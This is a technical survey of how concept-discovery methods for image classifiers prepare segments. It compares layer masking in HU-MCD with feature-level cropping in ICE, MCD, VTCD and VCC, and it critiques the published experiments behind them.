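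## Layer masking and HU-MCD: processing a segment in its original place

Layer masking keeps a segment at its original position and size, follows its exact outline, and runs a CNN only on the pixels inside it. A rectangular crop, by contrast, surrounds the segment with real pixels that often belong to something else. Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking for experiments that hide parts of a photograph. Grobrügge and colleagues adapted it to concept discovery in HU-MCD (Human-Understandable Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery).

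### Passing the mask through every layer

A fill colour enters the network at the input, and every later layer then treats it as part of the picture. Layer masking instead carries a second grid, the mask m, alongside the activations x. The mask is 1 at visible positions and 0 at hidden ones. A convolution or pooling layer g with a kernel k positions wide becomes

g_m(x, m) = ( g(Pad_k(x, m)), MaxPool_k(m) )

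At each such layer, the method does three things:

1. Set the hidden activations to zero, then fill a strip k positions wide along the edge of the visible region with averages of neighbouring activations. This is the Pad step, called neighbour padding.
2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Update the mask by max pooling with the layer's own kernel size and stride. An output position counts as visible if its kernel covered at least one visible position.

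The third step deliberately uses a loose criterion for which output positions count as visible. If every input position under the kernel had to be visible, the region would shrink at its edges with every 3×3 convolution, and a small segment would soon disappear.

In a ResNet, each block adds its result to a copy of its input, and the two can have different masks. Layer masking keeps only the positions visible in both:

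(x₁, m₁) + (x₂, m₂) = ( (x₁ + x₂) · m₁ · m₂, m₁ · m₂ )

This stops the visible region from growing with every block. Finally, the network averages each channel over the whole grid. Layer masking divides this average by the average of the mask:

h_m(x, m) = h(x · m) / h(m)

Suppose two of the 49 final positions are visible and a channel has the values 3 and 5 there. The channel's ordinary average is 8/49, or about 0.16, because the other 47 positions are zero. The mask's average is 2/49, or about 0.04. Dividing the first average by the second gives 4, the average over the visible positions.

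The rule for adding masks can lose thin segments. When a ResNet-50 block halves the grid, the copy of its input keeps only every second position. This happens three times after the grid reaches 56×56, so by the published formulas only every eighth row and column of that grid determines which final positions are visible. A lamp post 10 pixels wide covers about five columns of the 56×56 grid, so it would vanish in about three in eight cases, unless the code handles this separately. Balasubramanian and Feizi call the information lost at this step negligible in practice. That is plausible for their main experiments, which average over many levels of removal, but less plausible for a single thin segment with everything else hidden.

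### Neighbour padding on a small grid

Neighbour padding works outwards from the visible region, one ring of positions at a time. Each hidden position p next to the region receives the average of the known values in the 3×3 square N(p) around it:

fill(p) = Σ m(q) · x(q) / Σ m(q), summed over the positions q in N(p)

The newly filled positions then count as known, and the next ring is filled. In this example, the two left columns show a patch of fur and the two right columns are hidden.

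| Visible | Visible | Filled in round 1 | Filled in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.583 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.600 |

The value 0.60 in the middle row is the average of its three visible neighbours, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. In round 2, the position to its right receives the average of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60.

If the hidden positions contain zeros, applying a kernel with weights (−1, 1) to the middle row gives 0.1, −0.5 and 0, so the strongest response comes from the artificial edge. With neighbour padding, the outputs are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.02, and the edge no longer stands out from the fur. No information from the hidden pixels enters the calculation. The padding is still invented, though, and it is unusually smooth, since real objects seldom fade into a blur of their own colours.

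An ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one part of a method at a time, shows how much this step matters. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed segments from photographs step by step and plotted a ResNet-50's accuracy against the share removed. The area under this curve would be 1 for a network that was always right. Averaged over several kinds of segment and orders of removal, the areas were:

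| Method | Area under the accuracy curve |
|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.388 |
| Grey fill | 0.440 |
| Layer masking with zeros instead of neighbour padding | 0.450 |
| Layer masking in the first two residual blocks only | 0.510 |
| Layer masking in all layers | 0.560 |

Carrying the mask through the network without smoothing the edge gained only 0.01 over grey fill, while neighbour padding added another 0.11. The artificial edge therefore seems to cause much of the damage usually blamed on the fill colour. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the unsmoothed version, which uses zeros, creates a new edge at every layer, whereas grey fill creates one only at the input.

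Partial convolution, an earlier technique for filling holes in images, amplifies responses at the edge instead of smoothing them. When random 16-pixel patches were missing, it reached an area of 0.192, barely above the 0.181 for black fill.

### Removing superpixels and patches

The main experiments divided each photograph into about 200 pieces, either SLIC superpixels or 16×16-pixel squares. The table shows the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve when the pieces are removed in two different orders.

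| Method | Superpixels, random order | Superpixels, most salient first | Patches, random order | Patches, most salient first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.347 | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey fill | 0.418 | 0.234 | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.542 | 0.294 | 0.577 | 0.484 |

Layer masking did best in every column, and with half of the patches missing at random, accuracy stayed above 70%.

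Removing the most salient patches first should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones, because the classifier loses its best evidence early. With black and grey fill, removing random patches reduced accuracy more. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that randomly removed patches leave scattered holes that look like a maze or crossword, while salient patches tend to lie together and leave one large hole. Layer masking restored the expected order. A general gain in accuracy would not explain this, so it is strong evidence that layer masking removes most of the crossword effect.

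That advantage depends on how the network was trained. Some training procedures cover parts of the photographs with grey, among other alterations. The next table compares ordinary networks with networks trained this way when superpixels are removed in random order.

| Network | Grey in training? | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
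| AlexNet | No | 0.215 | 0.302 | 0.424 |
| DenseNet | No | 0.351 | 0.423 | 0.469 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 0.498 | 0.687 | 0.585 |
| MobileNet-v3 | Yes | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.520 |
| EfficientNet | Yes | 0.559 | 0.692 | 0.549 |

Training with grey reverses the ranking. Grey fill beat layer masking on all three networks trained with grey, and on EfficientNet even black fill did slightly better than layer masking. Layer masking therefore also gives the network something unfamiliar. The network has never processed the padded activations, and it handles them less well than grey it has learned to ignore.

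### Does the outline still give the object away?

Blacking out a pair of sunglasses leaves a sunglasses-shaped hole. To measure how much such outlines help a network recognize the hidden object, Balasubramanian and Feizi took photographs that the network classified correctly and masked the labelled object along its exact outline. They cut each mask into four squares of 112×112 pixels and moved each square to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask hides the same amount of the image, but its shape no longer reveals the object, and part of the object becomes visible again.

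On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the broken one. Balasubramanian and Feizi measure the gap between the two accuracies and take a wide gap to mean little reliance on the outline. The gap alone is weak evidence, because black fill also lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to the outline. When part of the object is visible, there is more accuracy to lose, so black fill would narrow the gap even if the outline revealed nothing.

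When the intact mask hid the object, the network was more accurate with black or grey fill than with layer masking. If the fill only damaged the input, it should have lowered accuracy, so some information about the object must have come from the hole itself. The fill colour can add to this effect, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. It can also mislead the network, as when black fill changed the prediction from prairie grouse to black grouse, a related bird.

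Training with grey patches only partly solved this problem. The retrained ResNet-50 tolerated grey fill well, but it still used the outlines of sunglasses and megaliths. In concept discovery, this matters most for background segments, such as a sky with a bird-shaped hole.

### Isolated pieces and the whole photograph

Most of these experiments remove some pieces, whereas concept discovery removes all but one. Two smaller tests come closer to that situation.

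In the first, Balasubramanian and Feizi shrank pairs of unrelated photographs and placed each photograph in an otherwise empty 224-pixel input. As the photographs became smaller, black and grey fill changed the similarity between each pair's features much more than layer masking did. If the features of all small segments become more like those of a grey image, a clustering algorithm has little information left for telling the segments apart.

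The second test cut a photograph into equal squares, ran the network on each square in its original place with everything else hidden, and summed the resulting features. It then compared the sum with the features of the intact photograph using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| Side of each square | Number of squares | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
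|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 56 pixels | 16 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 32 pixels | 49 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 16 pixels | 196 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

This is the best available evidence that layer masking brings a piece's activations closer to its contribution in the whole photograph. A 56-pixel square covers 6% of the image, which is a realistic size for a segment. The comparison is limited because errors in individual squares can cancel out in the sum, and because ResNet-50's features are never negative, so even unrelated images have a similarity above zero. The falling values in the last column show that isolating a square still changes its features. Some of that change is unavoidable because a small square no longer has its surroundings.

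### HU-MCD: segments, subspaces and scores

HU-MCD uses layer masking to embed segments that follow objects and their parts:

1. Cut 400 images of a class with the Segment Anything Model. Keep the finest division it offers, but only segments that cover at least 1% of the image.
2. Run a ResNet-50 on each segment with layer masking and record the last features before the class scores.
3. Group the features by sparse subspace clustering. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per image, between 11 and 20 for the classes tested.
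4. Keep clusters with more than 50 segments, and use PCA to describe each by the few directions along which its features vary most. These directions span the concept's subspace.

Sparse subspace clustering expresses each feature vector as a combination of as few others as possible, then groups the vectors that depend on one another. Suppose a faint tyre has the features (2, 1) and a clear one has (8, 4). K-means might separate them because they lie far apart, but subspace clustering groups them because one is a multiple of the other.

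The importance scores come from *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, the method that HU-MCD extends. Since only a linear step follows these features, HU-MCD can split a feature vector φ into one part per concept and a residual φ⊥ that no concept covers. If w holds the class's weights and b is a constant, the score of concept l is r(l) = w · φ(l), and

r(1) + … + r(n) + w · φ⊥ = w · φ = logit − b

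For example, the features might be φ = (2, 3, 1) and the weights w = (1, 2, −1). If the tyre concept covers the first feature and the lettering concept covers the second, tyres score 2, lettering scores 6 and the residual contributes −1. The total is 7, which is the logit without its constant. Grobrügge and colleagues say the scores reconstruct the full logit, but this is true only if the residual and the constant are included.

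To measure how much the concepts leave out, the method computes a completeness score,

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

where w⊥ is the part of the class's weights outside all the concepts. In the example, η = 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. For the ten ImageNet classes tested, it ranged from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans.

The sum is exact for a single run of the network, but HU-MCD runs the network separately on each segment. The scores within a segment add up to the logit for that segment alone, and the total across segments need not equal the logit for the photograph. The test with added squares shows how much the two values can differ. Layer masking therefore affects the importance scores as well as the clusters, whereas ACE takes at least its gradients from whole photographs.

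### An unmasked first convolution

HU-MCD changes layer masking in two ways. First, it passes the whole photograph through the first convolution and only then applies the mask. Segments from the Segment Anything Model often end exactly at an object's edge. Grobrügge and colleagues argue that neighbour padding would replace the surroundings of a tyre with more tyre colour and so erase its shape. Padding leaves the tyre's own pixels unchanged but removes the contrast between tyre and road that makes the outline visible.

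Balasubramanian and Feizi wanted to hide an object without revealing its shape, so a visible outline was a problem for them. HU-MCD is meant to show an object and preserve its shape, which makes the outline part of the content.

The change also lets in some of the surroundings. The first convolution in a ResNet-50 has a 7×7 kernel. If the mask update keeps every output whose kernel touches the segment, as in the original method, a kernel that overlaps only the segment's outermost row also covers six rows outside it. This band of context, which Grobrügge and colleagues call narrow, is wide compared with a small segment. The tyre from the earlier examples, about 45 by 30 pixels in a 224-pixel image, has an area of about 1,060 pixels, and a six-pixel band around it adds about 830 pixels of road and bodywork. For a round segment that covers 1% of the image, the smallest size HU-MCD accepts, the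 band is larger than the segment.

These pixels are real and influence only the activations near the edge, so the network receives a natural edge instead of an artificial one. However, a tyre concept can include some of the wheel arch, as with a tight rectangular crop.

The second change applies to segments that cover more than 25% of the image. HU-MCD shrinks their masks by the size of the first kernel. Otherwise, the band would reveal the outline of whatever the segment surrounds, such as the bird in the sky. If the mask loses seven pixels on every side, the kernel's reach of six pixels ends just inside the original segment, so the bird no longer affects the sky's activations. Shrinking the mask this much would remove 23% of the area of a square segment that covers a quarter of the image.

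This rule depends only on a segment's size, so it treats objects and backgrounds alike. A van that fills 20% of one photograph keeps its outline and a strip of road, while the same van at 30% of another loses both, along with its own rim. The rule could therefore put near and distant views of the same van into different concepts. A patch of sky below the threshold still shows the edge of the bird. Grobrügge and colleagues describe the rule as pragmatic and not flawless, and they did not test other thresholds.

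### What 41 people could match

Grobrügge and colleagues tested whether people understand the concepts. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, and participants picked the concept they thought the region belonged to. Each of the 41 participants answered one question per method in each of five classes, giving 205 answers per method.

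| Method | Correct answers | Concepts marked as recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% |

HU-MCD's lead is large and statistically significant, but it can't be attributed to layer masking, because HU-MCD also segments the images with a different algorithm, clusters the features differently and chooses its most influential concepts differently. Participants saw the finished pictures, and a segment that follows the edge of a wing is easier to name than a ragged superpixel, however the network processed it. Grobrügge and colleagues credit the Segment Anything Model for the clearer concepts.

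MCD's result supports this reading. MCD runs the network on whole photographs, so its features contain no fill colour or artificial outline, yet participants matched its concepts least often. They could recognise many of the concepts individually but struggled to tell them apart. Avoiding artifacts therefore isn't enough to make a concept understandable, and a high score in such a study is little evidence that a method has avoided them.

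### One method, three ways to prepare a segment

In the supplement, Grobrügge and colleagues report a more direct test comparing three versions of HU-MCD. The first used layer masking, the second left the segment in place and replaced everything outside it with grey, and the third cropped the segment, padded it with grey and enlarged it, as ACE does. The researchers ran deletion and insertion tests on 500 photographs, removing or revealing concepts in order of importance and tracking the network's accuracy.

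Layer masking did best in both tests, and the two grey versions performed about equally. All three versions follow the same procedure for segmentation and scoring. If the tests are sound, this is therefore the most direct evidence so far that how segments are prepared affects the quality of an explanation.

The result doesn't show which part of layer masking helps. This version also lets in the band of real surroundings that grey fill removes, and it averages features only over visible positions. If the grey versions used ordinary averaging, a tyre in its original place would have contributed to only a few of the 49 final positions, and grey would have dominated the rest. Averaging only the positions under the segment might close some of the gap without layer masking.

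Grobrügge and colleagues were surprised that the two grey versions performed alike, since an image with a small segment left in place contains far more grey than one with the segment enlarged. They conclude that scale and aspect ratio must matter. In their view, distortion cancelled out the benefit the enlarged segments got from having less grey.

The conclusion may be right, but it assumes that more grey does more harm. There are several reasons to doubt this:

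- The harm may level off. In the tests by Naseer and colleagues, ResNet-50's features had already lost most of their resemblance to the originals with a quarter of the patches black, so more black could do little further damage.
- Enlarging a segment also lengthens its artificial outline. The tyre's outline is about 120 pixels long in place and about 700 after stretching. Since neighbour padding accounted for most of layer masking's gain, the longer edge could cancel the benefit of less grey, with no role for scale.
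- Subspace clustering may tolerate varying amounts of grey. If a padded segment's features are a mixture of tyre and grey, all tyre segments lie in the plane spanned by those two, however much grey each contains.

The equal results may also depend on which network was used. Grobrügge and colleagues used ResNet-50 weights from *timm*, a software library that offers several versions, but did not say which they used. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* lists RandAugment, a set of random image alterations, in the training recipe. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* describes a version trained with a recipe from the paper "ResNet Strikes Back". Balasubramanian and Feizi cite the same paper for their grey-trained ResNet-50, and MCD's experiments used *timm* weights that also came from it. HU-MCD may therefore have explained a network that training had already made insensitive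 to grey. If so, the amount of grey would matter little, and the equal results would suggest that distortion also did little harm.

The three versions fill three cells of a two-by-two design:

| | In place | Cropped and enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Grey fill | Worse | About equally bad |
| Layer masking | Best | Not tested |

The missing version would enlarge a segment's bounding box and apply layer masking to the result. Neither cell of the bottom row would contain grey, so a drop from left to right would show that enlargement does harm. Running this version once with equal stretching in both directions and once with ACE's unequal stretching would separate the effect of scale from that of aspect ratio.

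### Follow-up work from 2025 and 2026

*ConceptScope* (2025), which finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder instead of segments, criticises HU-MCD as too coarse. It describes typical HU-MCD concepts as whole objects, parts or backgrounds, such as "airplane tail" or "sky", and reports that its own method can separate commercial from military aircraft. This limit probably comes from the segmentation more than from the masking, because a colour or texture that runs across several objects has no segment of its own.

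Other methods avoid changing the layers of a CNN. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses transformers and discards the tokens of hidden regions. It shows masked photographs that these transformers classify correctly and a ResNet-50 misclassifies, but these are only selected examples. Sridhar and colleagues object that changes such as layer masking are hard to build and tied to one architecture. They instead correct the network's outputs, which is simpler, but they did not compare this correction with layer masking.

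ConEx, the closest successor, also uses layer masking to embed segments in CNNs. At the first convolution, HU-MCD includes the segment's real surroundings, whereas ConEx replaces them with neighbour padding, which it does not use in later layers. Elisha and colleagues argue that this preserves fine boundaries, such as those of beaks and eyes, without leaking context. Grobrügge and colleagues rejected padding at this layer because they expected it to destroy that kind of detail.

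In the earlier ablation, replacing neighbour padding with zeros in every layer removed most of the benefit. This is evidence against ConEx's choice for the later layers, but Balasubramanian and Feizi report no result for ConEx's combination of masking every layer and padding only the first. To compare ConEx and HU-MCD directly, one could embed the same beaks and eyes with each method, then swap the background behind each bird. ConEx's activations should stay the same, and any change in HU-MCD's would measure how much of the concept comes from the six-pixel band.

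## Feature-level cropping: selecting activations from the whole image

HU-MCD and ConEx both limit how much of a segment's surroundings the network can process. Feature-level cropping instead runs the network once on the intact photograph, then selects the activations that lie under the segment. The network therefore never receives a fill colour, an artificial outline or a stretched segment, but the activations under a tyre, for example, also carry information about the road and the car.

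### Averaging under a mask

The mask of a segment is as detailed as the photograph, while the feature map is much coarser, so the first step is to scale the mask down. In a ResNet-50, each of the 7×7 final positions corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels in a 224-pixel photograph. Let m(p) be the share of that square that the segment covers. The segment's activation in channel k is the weighted average

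ā(k) = Σₚ m(p) · f(k, p) / Σₚ m(p)

The tyre from the earlier examples is about 45 by 30 pixels, roughly the area of one such square. Suppose it covers 60% of one square and 40% of a neighbouring one. The table shows one channel's activations in that part of the grid, with m(p) in brackets.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0) | 2 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 2 (0) | 8 (0.6) | 5 (0.4) |
| 0 (0) | 3 (0) | 1 (0) |

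The weights add up to 1, so the tyre's activation is 0.6 · 8 + 0.4 · 5 = 6.8. A plain average over the nine positions would give 2.4.

Layer masking ends with the same kind of average, but it hides the segment's surroundings in the earlier layers, whereas feature-level cropping applies the mask only after the network has processed the whole image.

Feature-level cropping also takes much less computation. It needs only one run of the network per photograph, however many segments there are, whereas ACE runs the network on up to 145 segments per photograph. If the remaining layers only average the activations and apply a linear step, the contributions of non-overlapping segments that cover the photograph add up exactly to its logit, apart from a constant. HU-MCD can't guarantee this because it runs the network separately on each segment.

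### ICE and MCD: no segments at all

The simplest version drops the segments and treats every position on the feature map as a data point. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach as ICE. A hundred photographs with 7×7 grids give 4,900 vectors of 2,048 activations each. ICE applies non-negative matrix factorisation to these vectors, as CRAFT later did to its crops. Because each vector still corresponds to a position, ICE can arrange the amounts of a concept into a map of where the concept appears.

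ICE does not use superpixels, although later papers disagree about this. In the ICE paper, Zhang and colleagues state that it replaces ACE's segments with activations from the feature map, and no step of their method cuts up the input image. Grobrügge and colleagues also write that ICE replaces segments with feature maps. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) instead groups ICE with methods that factorise "proposals", meaning regions of the input, which suggests superpixels or crops.

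The name of one baseline may have added to the confusion. Zhang and colleagues compare ICE with an "ACE baseline" that applies k-means to the same feature-map positions ICE uses, instead of clustering segments as ACE does. They assume that clustering segments would give similar vectors. If padding distorts a segment's activations, that assumption is wrong, so their comparison doesn't measure the effect of padding.

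The ICE paper shows how much the grouping matters when the activations stay the same. In its study, 157 participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
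| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF's lead over k-means is statistically significant only for Inception-V3, but both did far better than PCA on the two ResNet-50s. The results for ICE suggest that the lack of segments isn't why people matched MCD's concepts only 31.2% of the time in the study by Grobrügge and colleagues. However, Zhang and colleagues made their task for ICE easier by choosing photographs in which the target concept was strongly active.

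*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* starts from the same vectors, one per position, but groups them by sparse subspace clustering. It scores concepts with the method HU-MCD later adopted, applied to each grid position instead of each segment, which gives a heat map for every concept. All the vectors come from one run on the intact photograph, so a high score for the windows of a police van is part of the network's actual prediction.

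### Tubelets: segments drawn on the features

A single grid position is an arbitrary square, and concepts rarely fit into squares. Kowal, Dave and colleagues therefore let the features decide where the segments should be. Their method, Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), explains networks that process video. It runs the network on a whole clip and applies SLIC to the resulting activations Z instead of to the pixels. SLIC then groups neighbouring positions with similar activations into "tubelets", regions that extend through both space and time. The method averages the activations in each tubelet:

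T = GAP(SLIC(Z) ⊙ Z)

Here SLIC(Z) denotes the tubelets' masks, ⊙ multiplies position by position, and GAP is an average over space and time. As written, the average includes the zeros outside the tubelet, so a tubelet twice as large would produce a vector with twice the magnitude. Dividing by the size of the mask, as in the formula for the tyre, would prevent this.

VTCD then factorises these vectors into concepts with a variant of NMF that allows negative activations, which are common in transformers. The experiments used 30 videos, with SLIC set to 12 segments per clip.

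Kowal, Dave and colleagues give two reasons for segmenting the features. A video contains far more possible regions than a photograph, so running the network on each would take too long. Regions drawn by colour may also have little to do with what the network has encoded.

They compared tubelets with random crops on two networks. TCOW follows an object through a video even when something hides it, and VideoMAE recognises actions. The table summarises how well the networks performed as concepts were removed. The concepts were ranked the same way in every row. A good set of concepts gives a low number in the third column and a high one in the fourth.

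| Network | Regions | Most important removed first | Least important removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCOW | Random crops | 0.166 | 0.284 |
| TCOW | Tubelets | 0.102 | 0.288 |
| VideoMAE | Random crops | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| VideoMAE | Tubelets | 0.094 | 0.625 |

Tubelets found the important concepts more precisely than random crops did, and the unimportant ones about as precisely. This is evidence for using the features to determine the regions. It is weaker evidence for pooling activations from the whole input, because tubelets, unlike random crops, also follow an object from frame to frame.

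### The objection: activations include context

The *Visual Concept Connectome* is the most telling case, because its authors had everything they needed for feature-level cropping and decided against it. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, wanted to find concepts at several layers of a network and measure how the earlier ones contribute to the later ones. Their method works like this:

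1. Run the network on whole photographs and record the feature maps at several layers.
2. Divide the last map into segments with a version of SLIC that works inside a mask. Then divide each segment further using the features of the layer before it, and so on back to the earliest layer.
3. Scale each segment's mask up to the size of the photograph and set all pixels outside it to zero.
4. Run the network on each of these masked images, average the activations over the grid and cluster the results with k-means.

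After the second step, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis could simply average the activations they already have under each segment. They run the network again instead because those activations could include information from outside the segment.

The mixing could be serious in ResNet-50. The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* lists receptive fields 43, 99, 211 and 435 pixels wide at the ends of the network's four stages. The photograph is 224 pixels wide, so at the last stage a position in the middle of the grid can draw on all of it, and one in a corner on nearly all of it.

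These figures appear to be for the wrong network. They match the formula of Araujo, Norris and Sim exactly for ResNet-18, a smaller network. The usual PyTorch version of ResNet-50 has receptive fields of 35, 91, 267 and 427 pixels. (The original design places its strides slightly differently and reaches the 483 pixels mentioned earlier.) The objection holds with either set of figures.

Choosing an earlier layer has limited benefit. A square segment 112 pixels wide covers a quarter of the photograph. With the listed widths, about 39% of the positions under it have receptive fields that stay inside it at the first stage, 1.6% at the second, and none after that. The tyre is only 30 pixels high, so no position under it has a receptive field that stays inside it at any stage.

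A made-up example shows what this could do to an explanation. Suppose a network recognises police vans and a segment shows the asphalt under one. Let s be the activations that the asphalt would produce by itself, c the activations that come from its surroundings, and λ the share of the surroundings in the mix. If w holds the class's weights, the asphalt's contribution to the class score is proportional to

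w · [(1 − λ) · s + λ · c]

If asphalt alone contributes nothing (w · s = 0), the van contributes 10 (w · c = 10) and λ is 0.3, the asphalt gets a score of 3. A reader would conclude that the network uses the road to recognise police vans, even though all of the evidence came from the van.

### What the second run costs

Blanking out the surroundings stops this leak but brings back the problems of blank areas. According to its published formula, VCC leaves each segment in its original place. Its segments for ResNet-50 cover on average 48% of the image at the last stage and 4% at the first, so zeros fill on average 52% and 96% of the input, respectively. The plain average over the grid includes these blank positions.

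The blank areas may also affect the links between concepts. To find a concept's direction, VCC trains a classifier to separate the concept's masked segments from random images. If the random images are whole photographs, the direction can partly encode the blank area, as in ACE. Unlike ACE, VCC also uses the masked images to compute the gradients for the links between layers.

The resulting directions have some meaning. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis suppressed one concept per layer while the network processed ordinary photographs, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. For MobileNetv3, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.24 for concepts and 0.32 for random directions, and a lower area means a faster fall. But random directions are a weak baseline. Most directions along which real activations vary would probably do better, including one somewhat contaminated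 by blank areas.

They could have measured the trade-off directly by clustering the same segments twice, once with activations from the whole photographs and once with those from the masked images. The paper doesn't report such a comparison.

### Do the segments match the receptive fields?

The paper compares the sizes of its segments with ACE's, as a share of the whole image. The reasoning is that concepts should be larger in layers with larger receptive fields, whereas ACE's superpixels are the same size for every layer.

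| Stage | Receptive field listed for ResNet-50 | ACE, ResNet-50 | VCC, ResNet-50 | VCC, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 pixels | 2.4% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 99 pixels | 2.0% | 11.9% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 211 pixels | 1.9% | 23.9% | 35.8% |
| 4 | 435 pixels | 2.1% | 47.9% | 54.1% |

VCC's segments grow with the receptive field, but they would grow anyway, because the method cuts each early segment out of a larger later one. The paper lists the receptive field of the transformer in the last column as 224 pixels at all four layers, since every token can use information from every other. Its segments still grow from 10% to 54% of the image. Segments cover about half the image at the last stage because the rule that chooses the number of segments can't choose fewer than two, and two segments cover half the image each.

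Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis acknowledge that the match is expected by design, but the comparison does show that ACE's superpixels are tiny relative to the area that affects an activation in a late layer. A 2% superpixel may be too small to contain what a position in the last layer responds to, and padding or stretching it can't supply the rest.

### In defence of context

The receptive field is an upper limit, and the actual mixing is weaker because pixels near the centre count most. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) argued in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, an early version of MCD, that maps based on receptive fields often overestimate the area that matters. They instead enlarged the feature map to the size of the photograph. For basketball photographs and a VGG-16, this produced separate concepts for shirts, heads, the ball and the gym's floor and walls.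 These would have been hard to tell apart if every position had mostly reflected the whole scene. However, this evidence comes from selected examples rather than a measurement.

Kowal, Dave and colleagues measured how well VTCD's concepts match objects in TCOW, a transformer, where nothing in the architecture forces a token to stay local. TCOW's training task determines which objects it should represent, so they compared each of these with the concept that matched it best. The overlap (mean intersection over union) was 73.8% for containers, close to the 78.2% of TCOW's own trained output. It was 69.7% for objects that hide the target, against 76.8%, but only 19.2% for the target itself, against 36.8%. So the activations at a place tend to describe the object there, but they can still contain context, just as the asphalt's score of 3 in the made-up example would appear under the van.

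The more basic reply is that context is part of what the network represents. A network trained on photographs has never processed a tyre without its surroundings, and its class score depends on the activations the tyre produces as part of the car. If the positions over the asphalt add 3 to the logit, that contribution is part of the score the network computed. Removing the context would give a cleaner account, but it would describe activations that the network didn't compute for that image.

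Some concepts also depend on their context. *ConceptScope*, which learns concepts from the activations of whole images, found separate concepts for landing and flying aircraft. A segment containing only the aircraft might include its wheels but would leave out the runway.

I think of the two choices as answers to different questions, and neither one as the correct version of the other.

Averaging a region's activations from the whole photograph shows what the network represented there and how much the region added to the score. Running the network on an isolated segment instead shows how it would respond to the pattern without its usual surroundings, provided the fill doesn't trigger a response of its own.

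When inspecting metal castings, for example, an expert may want to know whether the network responds to a pinhole or to traces of the mould that the defective parts came from. With feature-level cropping, the activations at the pinhole could also contain information about the mould, so a high score there wouldn't show which one the network responds to. Showing the network only the pinhole, with the rest of the image masked out, could show this, but only if the network doesn't respond to the edge of the mask as if it were a defect.

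### Coarse grids and blurred borders

Feature-level cropping also loses detail. ACE enlarges the tyre until it covers about 79% of the input, or 39 of the 49 final positions. In the whole photograph, the tyre covers the equivalent of one position. A lamp post 10 pixels wide covers less than a third of the width of a 32-pixel square, so the activations at every position along it mix lamp post and sky. Scaling the mask down more carefully can't separate the two, because the network has already mixed them.

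Earlier layers have finer grids (14×14, 28×28 and 56×56 positions in a ResNet-50) and smaller receptive fields, so they reduce the blur and the leakage. However, they mostly represent edges, colours and textures, so a method for finding tyres or police logos usually needs a later layer.

The coarse grid also affects the pictures that people see. To draw a concept on the photograph, MCD enlarges its 7×7 map by interpolation. ICE shows only the regions where the map exceeds half of its range. If one position has the value 1 and its neighbour 0, the border appears halfway between their centres, wherever the real edge lies, so it can be off by up to 16 pixels, more than half the height of the tyre. Grobrügge and colleagues describe MCD's regions as ambiguous and block-like, which was one of their reasons for using the Segment Anything Model in HU-MCD.

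Kowal, Dave and colleagues measured how much the coarse grid reduces accuracy. They used VTCD's concepts to outline moving objects in a standard set of videos, then passed points and a box from each outline to the Segment Anything Model to get a sharper one. The table shows the overlap with hand-drawn outlines.

| Network | VTCD alone | With the Segment Anything Model |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, trained without labels | 45.0% | 68.1% |
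| VideoMAE, trained on actions | 43.1% | 66.6% |
| InternVideo | 45.8% | 68.0% |

The concepts roughly matched the right objects, and much of the error was in the outlines. The sharper outline comes from a different network. It makes the picture easier to read but doesn't make the explained network's activations more precise, so a crisp border around a tyre could make people too confident that the concept contains only the tyre.

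### Transformer tokens in 2026

In a transformer, each token serves as a grid position. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, slides on work in progress, Puścian (2026) applied MCD to SigLIP, a network that matches images with text and turns each image into 196 patch tokens.

Before clustering, Puścian removed the two directions along which the tokens varied most, which lowered the average cosine similarity between pairs of image tokens from 0.274 to 0.007. Nearly all of the similarity between unrelated patches had come from those two directions. So even when the image is intact, the network can add a component that many tokens share whatever they show, and this could distort the clusters much as grey padding might in ACE. Unlike padding, this component is part of how the network normally works, so removing it also removes some of what the network actually computes.

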